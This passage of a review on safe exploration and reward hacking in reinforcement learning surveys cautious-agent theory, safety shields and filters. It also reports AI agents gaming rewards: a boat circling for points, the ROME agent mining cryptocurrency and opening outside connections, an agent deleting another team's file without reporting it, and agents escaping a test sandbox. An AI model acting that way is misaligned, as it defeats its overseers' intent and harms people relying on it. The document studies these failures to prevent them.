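Here $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in a world that matches the real one until event $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. No observation can distinguish this world from the real one before $E$ happens. In the earlier argument, an asymptotically optimal agent had to test whether an untried action leads to heaven. A sufficiently pessimistic agent must instead allow for the possibility that the action leads to disaster. The worst-case value of causing $E$ is then zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor.

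The designers don't need to define the disaster or even think of it, as long as a program could recognise it within the computing limits of the agent's models. But if $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999 percent. Starting with a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help, because the agent then has stronger beliefs about the true world when it begins to act.

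An agent this cautious can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 0.5, and the pessimistic agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. The main obstacle is computation. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only with very simple sets of models. Its guarantee of good performance also puts no limit on how long the agent may take to get there.

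### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and his co-authors obtain results for finite runs by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's choice in that state, they assume

$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

The left side measures how much safety changes when the agent, in state $s$, copies what the mentor did in another state $s'$. It must be small when the two states are close. For example, if a mentor has shown the robot how to cross a bridge in light rain, the same action should be nearly as safe in slightly heavier rain.

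At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If this state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it follows the proposal. It also asks for help at random times so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had introduced this approach with the sole aim of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues show that it also leads to high reward. Both regret and the number of requests grow as

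$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

up to logarithms and constants, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and went his own way. If the mentor reaches the good street and the agent falls into the canal, the agent is charged for every later step. The result holds even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

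The growth rate is a serious limitation. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 32,000 requests for help with one dimension and 530,000 with ten, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. The agent also has to measure exactly how far each state is from earlier ones, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a more practical version, in which agents in simulated control tasks learn to recognise and avoid states they cannot leave by themselves, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. An agent that enters such a state anyway asks for help. This approach needed less training and fewer interventions than existing methods. Asking for help works because these states are traps only for the robot, and a person can put the object back.

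### Learning when to do nothing

A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can abstain instead. In each round, the agent sees an input and either does nothing and receives a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive for the most familiar input and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. For the robot, the input might be the density of the fog, and doing nothing might mean staying in the depot.

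They prove two impossibility results. The first concerns agents that always act in the first round, as standard bandit algorithms do when they try each option once. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, some reward function gives such an agent infinite expected regret.

The second result shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In one world, acting always gives a reward of 1, so an agent that always abstains misses a total reward of $T$. In another, acting once causes a loss of $LT-1$. The agent can't tell which world it is in without acting, and either mistake causes a loss proportional to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds.

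Between these extremes, learning is possible. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm trusts only inputs within a distance of $\ln T$ from the familiar one and always abstains outside that region. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each cell until the data show that acting there is harmful. Mistakes inside the region may be bad, but the limit on distance also limits the loss. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, expected regret grows at most as

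$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr\bigl(\text{distance} \ge \ln T\bigr)$$

ignoring constants. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Both terms grow more slowly than $T$, but the logarithms matter. An agent that never acts has regret of at most $T$. With one dimension and all constants set to 1, the first term alone doesn't drop below $T$ until about 24 million rounds.

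The model also has no true traps. A loss can be enormous, but the next round starts afresh, and a long enough run could make up for it. Doing nothing is always safe in the model, whereas a robot that stops to avoid a risk could be hit by a train if it stops on a level crossing.

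## Can exploration be kept within safe limits?

Exploration can stay within safe limits if someone supplies enough knowledge beforehand, such as a rule to obey, a safe way to begin or a working backup controller. The strongest guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to check on a real robot, and violations still occurred in recent hardware experiments.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent explores by taking actions whose consequences it doesn't understand well, and that outside a video game a bad choice may destroy the agent or trap it. Common exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy and R-MAX do nothing to avoid such dangers.

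They add that exploring by following one coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than acting at random. Suppose the last correct press on the 20-position combination lock opens a trapdoor. An agent that presses buttons at random falls through it about once in a million attempts, but the optimistic planner falls through within 21 attempts.

It often takes little knowledge to foresee a danger. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers, for whom buying a book is clearly safer than buying a tiger. Engineers build such knowledge into agents by hand, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if there are only a few dangers and the engineers know them all, but an agent that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways to list.

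The paper therefore lists six more general remedies. An agent can give more weight to the worst outcomes, learn from demonstrations, or explore in a simulator. It can also explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm, take only risks that a trusted policy could recover from, or ask a person. People can't check every action if the agent acts too often or too fast, so the agent has to judge for itself which actions are risky.

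### What a safety guarantee can mean

Suppose the delivery robot may have at most one collision per 100 trips on average. This rule limits average harm but still allows ten collisions in a thousand trips.

If only the final policy has to meet the limit, the robot may crash on every training trip. That is acceptable in a simulator. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, states a much stricter requirement for robots that learn among people: the robot should never injure anyone while it explores.

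### Limits on average cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost function and a cost limit $d$ to an ordinary MDP. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, usually discounted in the same way. Designers can then state an acceptable collision rate directly, without deciding how many late parcels a collision is worth.

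One common method penalizes the agent for unsafe behavior and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. The weight rises while the average amount of unsafe behavior is above the limit and falls while it is below. Such methods can converge to an acceptable final policy, but they increase the weight only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit as well. Their algorithm, CPO, collects data with the current policy and estimates how small changes to it would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within $d$ and the new policy differs from the old one by at most $\delta$, measured as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The true cost of the new policy is at most

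$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest difference, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected cost. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, but an agent with a cost of 1 at every step would reach only 100. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would never exceed the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

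In 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated control tasks (18 by Packt's count) for testing safe exploration algorithms. Researchers still use it to compare algorithms by their reward and by how well they avoid serious mistakes during training. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration.

### Shields that enforce a rule

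A shield can prevent violations from the first action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues start from a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One of their example rules requires a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it has been opened. The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment, which must include everything the real environment might do.

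A program treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move and the shield responds with an action. It finds every state from which the shield can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. During learning, the shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces any action that would leave these states.

The shield has to act well before a violation. If the robot drives towards the canal at 5 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 6.25 metres to stop, so the shield must apply the brakes at least that far from the canal.

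The shield's guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, during and after training. The shield doesn't require information about the reward or about any part of the environment that is irrelevant to the rule. But it can't prevent a harm that nobody wrote a rule against, and its guarantee fails if the real environment behaves in a way that the model doesn't include.

### Growing a safe set

Engineers sometimes know one safe way to act but not how far they can safely depart from it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a set of settings known to be safe and expands it step by step.

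Suppose engineers want to know how fast the robot can safely take a bend beside the canal. They have measured that at 2 metres per second, its wheels stay at least 0.6 metres from the edge. They also know that each extra metre per second reduces this margin by at most 0.3 metres. All speeds up to 4 metres per second must therefore be safe, although the robot has never driven that fast. It tries 4, measures a margin of 0.45 metres, and can now safely go up to 5.5.

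The method needs a safe starting point and a limit on how quickly safety can change. If the margin can actually shrink by 0.5 metres for each extra metre per second of speed, and the assumed limit is lower, the robot may end up in the canal on the first step.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extend the idea to an agent that moves between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, estimates the safety of nearby places from measurements at those it has visited. It also avoids places it could not leave safely, such as a ledge that is safe to stand on but has no safe way off. They prove that it explores all of the safely reachable region without violating the safety constraint, and they demonstrate it on terrain maps for a rover.

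### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

According to As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, methods that maintain an explicit safe set have worked well on real systems but are limited to simple controllers with few settings. ActSafe instead learns a model of the environment and keeps a set of plausible models, $\mathcal{M}_n$, that fit the data from the first $n$ episodes. In the version that As and colleagues use in practice, a policy is allowed only if

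$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

so that even the most pessimistic plausible model predicts an acceptable cost. For example, five models might predict 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.15 collisions per trip for a new route. The average is 0.054, but with a limit of 0.1 the agent rejects the route because of the last prediction. If more data from nearby streets bring that prediction down to 0.06, the agent may try the route.

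ActSafe works in two stages. In the first stage, it ignores the task and picks the allowed policy that visits the states where its models' predictions are least certain. Visiting those states narrows the range of predictions, so more policies become allowed. In the second stage, it picks the allowed policy with the highest reward, as predicted by the most optimistic plausible model.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning, including the first. The proof requires an initial set of safe policies, an environment that responds smoothly to the agent's actions, and uncertainty estimates that include the true environment. Because the guarantee applies to the average cost, the actual cost in a given episode can still exceed the limit.

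In two simple simulated balancing tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, but a version without the pessimism did. The version for camera images uses neural networks, which can't predict danger before training, so it had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty. The guarantee doesn't cover this period. After the warm-up, it had much lower safety costs on Safety Gym tasks than earlier methods, with slightly less reward than the best of them.

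### A backup policy that takes over

An agent can also explore more boldly if a safety policy is ready to take control. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first train this policy in a simulator, where it can practise from any starting position. It learns to bring the system back to a safe region, and to predict how many steps this will take and how close to failure the system will come.

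A second policy then learns the actual task. At each step, the agent looks at the worst 10 percent of the predicted outcomes. In one task, a cart had to reach different target positions while balancing a pole. The safety policy took over when the predicted time to return to the safe region exceeded 70 steps, and gave back control when it fell below 30.

In 12 runs of 500,000 steps each, the cart made at most 27 mistakes per run. A simulated drone made at most seven per run of a million steps, and some runs of both tasks had none. All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. The number of mistakes depended strongly on the earlier training. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run.

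*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a similar arrangement. Its method, SOOPER, tracks the cost so far in each episode. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then letting the backup policy finish. If the total reaches the limit, the backup takes over at once.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.4. It may take an action with a predicted further cost of 0.5, because the total would be 0.9. If the next action would bring the predicted total to 1.1, the backup policy controls the robot instead. As with ActSafe, if the assumptions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The backup policy must be safe under every model that is plausible at the start.

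### Undoing a bad move

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) try to make mistakes reversible. Their agent estimates how reversible each action is by checking whether it gets back to the previous state within a fixed number of steps, and it penalizes actions that are hard to reverse. If an action turns out much worse than expected, a separate rollback operation returns the agent to the state it was in before.

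In a grid world with a cliff, an ordinary Q-learning agent fell an average of 2.21 times per episode. The full method, which includes rollback and a reversibility penalty, reduced this to 0.004. Rollback alone worked equally well, but the penalty alone led to 2.38 falls, slightly more than ordinary Q-learning.

In a second task, a taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger. Illegal pick-ups and drop-offs fell from 110 to 0.07 per episode, but the agent used 111.5 rollbacks per episode. This suggests that it kept trying illegal actions about as often as before and that the simulator undid them. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that restoring an earlier state can be difficult in real systems. For example, a robot that ends up in the canal can use this method only if somebody can return it to the road undamaged.

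| Method | Needed in advance | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the price of cost | costs and a limit | average cost within the limit in the final policy |
| CPO | costs, a limit and an acceptable first policy | average cost near the limit after each update |
| Shield | a rule and a cautious model of the environment | no violation of the rule during or after learning |
| SafeMDP | a safe start and a limit on how quickly safety changes | no violation during exploration |
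| ActSafe, SOOPER | safe policies and reliable uncertainty estimates | expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability |
| Pre-trained safety policy | a simulator for practice | fewer violations, without a guarantee |
| Rollback | a way to restore the previous state | fewer lasting mistakes, without a guarantee |

### Results on real robots

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup policy came from a simulator, and the car continued to learn on the track. In five repetitions, it eventually earned about twice the backup's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. The car started again after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn without such resets. They also leave open how to guarantee that the agent avoids particular states, which would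 be stricter than limiting expected cost.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a robot arm to insert a USB connector into a motherboard slot without touching forbidden areas or pressing too hard. For each proposed action, a neural network estimates the risk of a violation and its own uncertainty. If either is too high, a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations takes over.

Each method had three training sessions of three hours. Without a safety filter, the arm had 56 unsafe events per session on average. An older type of filter that considers only predicted risk reduced this to 35, and SEVI reduced it to 15, or one every 12 minutes. When Shithil and Liu switched off SEVI's uncertainty check, the number rose to 32. The full version of SEVI also learned the task best, with a final success rate of 83 percent, compared with 71 percent for the unfiltered arm. They state that SEVI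 doesn't guarantee zero violations. It also needs examples of failure before learning starts, so somebody has to cause failures deliberately or collect examples from earlier work.

Filters can also protect a robot after training. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts a trained policy's commands to keep joint positions, speeds and forces within limits and to avoid collisions. It eliminated violations on a robot arm and reduced them from 10.04 to 0.80 per second on a humanoid robot. Many of these violations may do no damage.

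*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports fewer falls during training for a four-legged robot, but only in simulation. The paper warns that its recovery controller can fail and that the method doesn't replace emergency stops or human supervision.

### When the reward lies outside the safe set

A safe set can keep an agent from reaching the reward it is looking for. Suppose the robot shakes dangerously at 6 to 7 metres per second but runs smoothly again at 8. If a method extends the safe set in small certified steps, it will stop at 6, and the robot will never learn that 8 is safe. ActSafe has the same limit because it guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach through a series of certified steps.

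Sparse rewards make this worse because the agent gets no reward for moving towards the edge of the safe set. ActSafe's first stage helps by rewarding the agent for reducing its uncertainty. In three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the cost limit once. But even a strong incentive to explore doesn't help the robot cross a gap that it can't certify as safe.

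Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER eventually approaches the best policy that respects the cost limit, even if the agent can't certify that policy at first. However, they assume that, from any state, the backup policy's future cost is no higher than the best policy's. For example, if the unexplored part of town is across a frozen canal, the agent must already have a backup policy that works on ice.

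Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues measured how much caution reduced performance. Their cart reached 70 percent of its targets, compared with about 98 percent for an agent without safety measures. This was partly because some targets were near the ends of the track. When they set both switching thresholds at 30 steps, no run had any mistakes, but the cart reached very few targets. The drone reached almost as many targets as one without safety measures, so the loss in performance depends on the task. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests on a real robot arm, where some competing methods hit obstacles and others became too cautious after safety filtering.

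### When a safety certificate goes out of date

A correct certificate can become false when the environment changes. If ice reduces the robot's braking from 2 to 0.5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance at 5 metres per second grows from 6.25 to 25 metres. A shield that still calculates with dry-road braking will brake too late and will not detect the error.

In the idealised version of ActSafe, the set of policies considered safe can only grow, so a policy that was safe in summer is still considered safe in winter, even if conditions have changed. The practical version recalculates which policies are safe, but it learns from all the data collected so far, so old observations can hide a recent change.

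Learned safety checks have a similar weakness. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that such checks could fail silently on unfamiliar data. Shithil and Liu tested this by adding unfamiliar objects and changing the layout of the cables around the USB slot. The share of unsafe attempts that SEVI identified fell from 82 to 57 percent, even though its uncertainty estimate is meant to detect unfamiliar situations.

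Discarding old data would remove outdated certificates, but it would also shrink the safe set back towards the agent's initial policies, which may no longer be safe either.

Changes for the better are also hard to detect. Suppose the robot has ruled out a weak bridge and the council then repairs it. Scheduled probes would reveal the repair, but the robot would have to drive onto a bridge it has evidence is dangerous. To learn about the repair safely, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an engineer's inspection report.

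## What happens when an agent tries something its designers did not foresee?

If the reward happens to favour an unforeseen action, training makes the agent repeat it, so an action that was extremely rare can become normal behaviour. Shields and cost limits don't reliably prevent this, because they cover only the dangers that somebody has specified.

An agent learns an unforeseen action only if exploration produces it at least once and the reward then makes it more frequent. A flaw in the reward does no harm if the agent never finds it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviour the reward evaluates. A model could therefore, in principle, influence its own training by declining to try certain actions.

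Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on reward hacks.

### From one attempt in 10,000 to nearly all of them

Suppose engineers train the delivery robot in a simulator, where it earns a reward of 1 if a sensor at the hospital's loading bay detects the parcel's tag on time. The robot has to cross a crowded yard to reach the bay, and it succeeds in 60 percent of normal attempts. In one of every 10,000 attempts, it drives past the hospital without stopping. This always earns the reward because the sensor can read the tag from the road, but nobody receives the parcel.

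In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the probability of each behaviour by $e^{\eta \bar r}$, where $\bar r$ is its average reward and $\eta$ a learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If $p$ is the share of attempts that use the exploit, its odds after one update are

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\eta(\bar r_{\text{exploit}} - \bar r_{\text{normal}})}$$

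With $\eta = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the odds grow by 22 percent per update:

| Updates | Share of attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 percent |
| 20 | 0.5 percent |
| 40 | 23 percent |
| 46 | 50 percent |
| 60 | 94 percent |
| 69 | 99 percent |

An engineer who watches 100 attempts after 20 updates still has a 58 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from 0.6 to nearly 1, so the robot appears on the training chart to be getting better at deliveries.

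Exploits spread fastest on tasks that the agent can't yet do properly. If the robot's normal deliveries succeeded 95 percent of the time, the exploit would need 368 updates to reach half of all attempts, but it would need only 18 if they never succeeded.

Real training can reward only behavior that occurs in its samples, but the model leaves out the search for the first exploit. With 256 attempts per update, the robot first drives past the hospital after 39 updates on average. A run of 5,000 attempts has a 61 percent chance of never producing the exploit. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the first discovery would take ten times as many attempts, but the takeover in the table would need only about 12 more updates.

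Sometimes an agent never finds an exploit. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, reports that the group's attempts to produce reward hacking through RL were not making progress. The group switched to training models directly on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit. Even then, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, failed to find many types of hack.

### What makes a trait spread

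The same calculation applies to any trait that some attempts show and others don't. When the updates are small, its share changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ is the average reward of attempts that show the trait and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ that of the others. The trait need not have caused the difference. If a robot that hums on its way also tends to take the faster route, training will make humming more common.

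Rewarding only the final outcome makes such accidents easy. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's system for training agents inside the same software that will run them in use. With about 6,000 training examples, the system raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 41.8 to 56.4 percent. The reward depends on the final outcome and is the same for every part of an attempt, so a useless or harmful step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that fixed the bug.

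How the software counts training samples can affect what training reinforces. It may split one attempt into several samples, for example when an agent starts helpers or summarises its notes. Coding runs by He et al. produced an average of 2.4 samples per attempt. Suppose a successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and yields three samples, while a failed one earns 0 and yields one. The average reward, used as the baseline, is 0.5 if the system counts attempts but 0.75 if it counts samples. Counting samples therefore leaves each sample from the successful attempt only 0.25 above the baseline instead of 0.5. He et al. recommend counting attempts, so that the way an attempt happens to be split doesn't change the baseline.

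Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD) is a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Arguments about why misaligned traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and TSD gives researchers quantities they can compare and test. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework in experiments on several RL pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

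A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose that in each environment, one attempt in 100 uses a trick that works only there, and one in a million uses a general strategy of working out what the scorer checks and satisfying it. Both have the same advantage over ordinary behaviour as the exploit above, and training lasts 100 updates. In a single environment, the local trick comes to dominate, and the general strategy ends up in about one attempt in 10,000. If training is spread over ten environments, each local trick grows for only ten updates, while the general strategy grows for all 100 and ends up in 99.8 percent of attempts.

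*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. Both calculations assume that a strategy learned in one environment carries over fully to the next, which needs to be tested experimentally.

What a language model learned before RL also has a large influence on what RL amplifies. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits that are already common gain the most. In the formula above, with the same difference in reward as in the exploit example, one update raises the frequency of a trait found in 10 percent of attempts by 1.8 percentage points, and that of a trait found in 0.1 percent by 0.02 percentage points.

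### Bad surprises and good ones

The best-known early case comes from an experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The designers of the experiment assumed that a high score would mean a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

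In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the physics engine let an agent push itself along while it stood on the box.

The same kind of search also finds behaviors that designers welcome, such as the mid-jump throw that landed blocks on the highest rock of the simulated islands. Google DeepMind (2020) calls specification gaming the other side of an agent's ingenuity.

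Neither surprise nor a high reward distinguishes a discovery from a hack. It helps to check, separately from the reward, whether the agent achieved the outcome the designers wanted. The boat fails this check because it never finishes the race, whereas the block does land on the rock. The hide-and-seek trick is harder to classify. The seekers found the hiders, so it was good play within the game, but it would have been worthless if the researchers had wanted to learn how robots would search a building.

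An agent can reach the intended outcome and still do something unacceptable on the way. A delivery robot judged only on whether it arrives on time could succeed by driving through a playground. Designers therefore also have to consider the agent's side effects, but they can't list every possible one in advance.

### ROME: mining that no task had asked for

A more serious case occurred while an Alibaba-linked team was training ROME, a language model for programming and other work with software tools. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. These included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

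The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. When the researchers compared the firewall's records with their own, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions responsible. In one case it opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let incoming traffic bypass the firewall. In another it used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been asked to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

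The account is good evidence that the agent took these actions, but much weaker evidence about why. *Let It Flow* attributes them to autonomous tool use under RL. Its account of the incident does not include the number of episodes or their rate over time, so readers cannot tell whether the behaviour was very rare or becoming more common, which would be different problems.

The account also doesn't show that reward reinforced the mining. Mining doesn't make a program pass its tests, and if attempts with mining succeeded exactly as often as attempts without it, reward would on average neither encourage nor discourage it. Mining could still have become more common if it tended to occur in attempts that succeeded for other reasons. For example, if 70 percent of attempts with mining succeeded, perhaps because they also made more use of tools, and 60 percent of the others did, the odds of mining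 would grow by about 5 percent per update in the simple model above. The incident report doesn't compare success rates with and without mining.

The behaviour may have begun before RL rather than with exploration during it. ROME had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and text, and on about 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour from stronger models. It may have learned from this data how to do such things, and perhaps in what circumstances people do them. To find out, the team would have to test copies of the model from before and after RL on the same tasks and count the violations.

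### How often do current agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models. It includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

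Further scores appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Runs with cheating, percent |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

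Such a wide spread suggests that it is possible to train capable agents that don't cheat often. But the test measures finished models, so it can't show which differences in training produced the spread, or whether a model discovered its cheats during RL.

The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 earlier models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the scoring functions. The rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. The two tests used different models and definitions, so their rates don't show whether cheating has become more or less common.

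Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat more often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, including kinds of agents that rarely cheated alone.

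In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Most agents therefore don't have to explore to discover an exploit. Once one agent in a large team finds it, the others can read about it and use it without a training update.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. It has an advantage over a written rule because it reduces the harm even from actions nobody foresaw. ROME's training system gave each task its own sandbox and could restrict each sandbox's network access separately, but the agent still acted outside the intended limits. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

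These cases support using stronger sandboxes with several layers. But even a perfect sandbox doesn't change the reward. If the exploit works inside the sandbox, as driving past the hospital does in the simulator, training will still make it the agent's dominant behavior, and the agent will keep that habit outside the sandbox.

### Repaired rewards

Correcting the reward attacks the cause. For the boat, the flaw was that points for targets could outweigh finishing the race. Google DeepMind notes that extra rewards for progress can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Such a reward has the form

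$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is a measure of how promising state $s$ is, such as the distance the boat has covered along the course. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that moves from 40 to 50 metres gains 10 points and loses them again when it returns to 40. Circling earns nothing. The designers do need a good measure of progress, though, which is hard to write for a task like "improve this program".

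For programming tasks, the fix is usually better tests. *Let It Flow* warns that fragile or incomplete tests reward bad solutions, and the agent can then learn to exploit the tests instead of solving the task. ROME's developers used a language model to look for solutions that pass every test but miss the real goal. They also filtered recorded attempts in four stages: simple rules, a language-model judge, a new run in a sandbox, and human expert review of a sample.

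In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used past incidents to identify eight recurring flaws in tests for agents and turned them into a checklist for designers. The checklist helps against flaws that have occurred before, but after each repair the agent keeps searching for ways to earn the new reward. If engineers fix a flaw that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, the next may turn up once in 100,000, and a large training run will reach that too.

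A repair can also work after an exploit has taken over. If the hospital sensor stops reading tags from the road, the exploit earns nothing, and in the simple model its share falls from 99 percent back to one in 10,000 within 46 updates. Real models may not recover as fully. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other, more serious ways. It is therefore much better to fix the reward before the agent finds the flaw.

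### Monitoring

The ROME team learned of the violations from the firewall, not from its training charts. Monitoring an agent's actions independently of its reward can catch behaviour that the reward does not account for.

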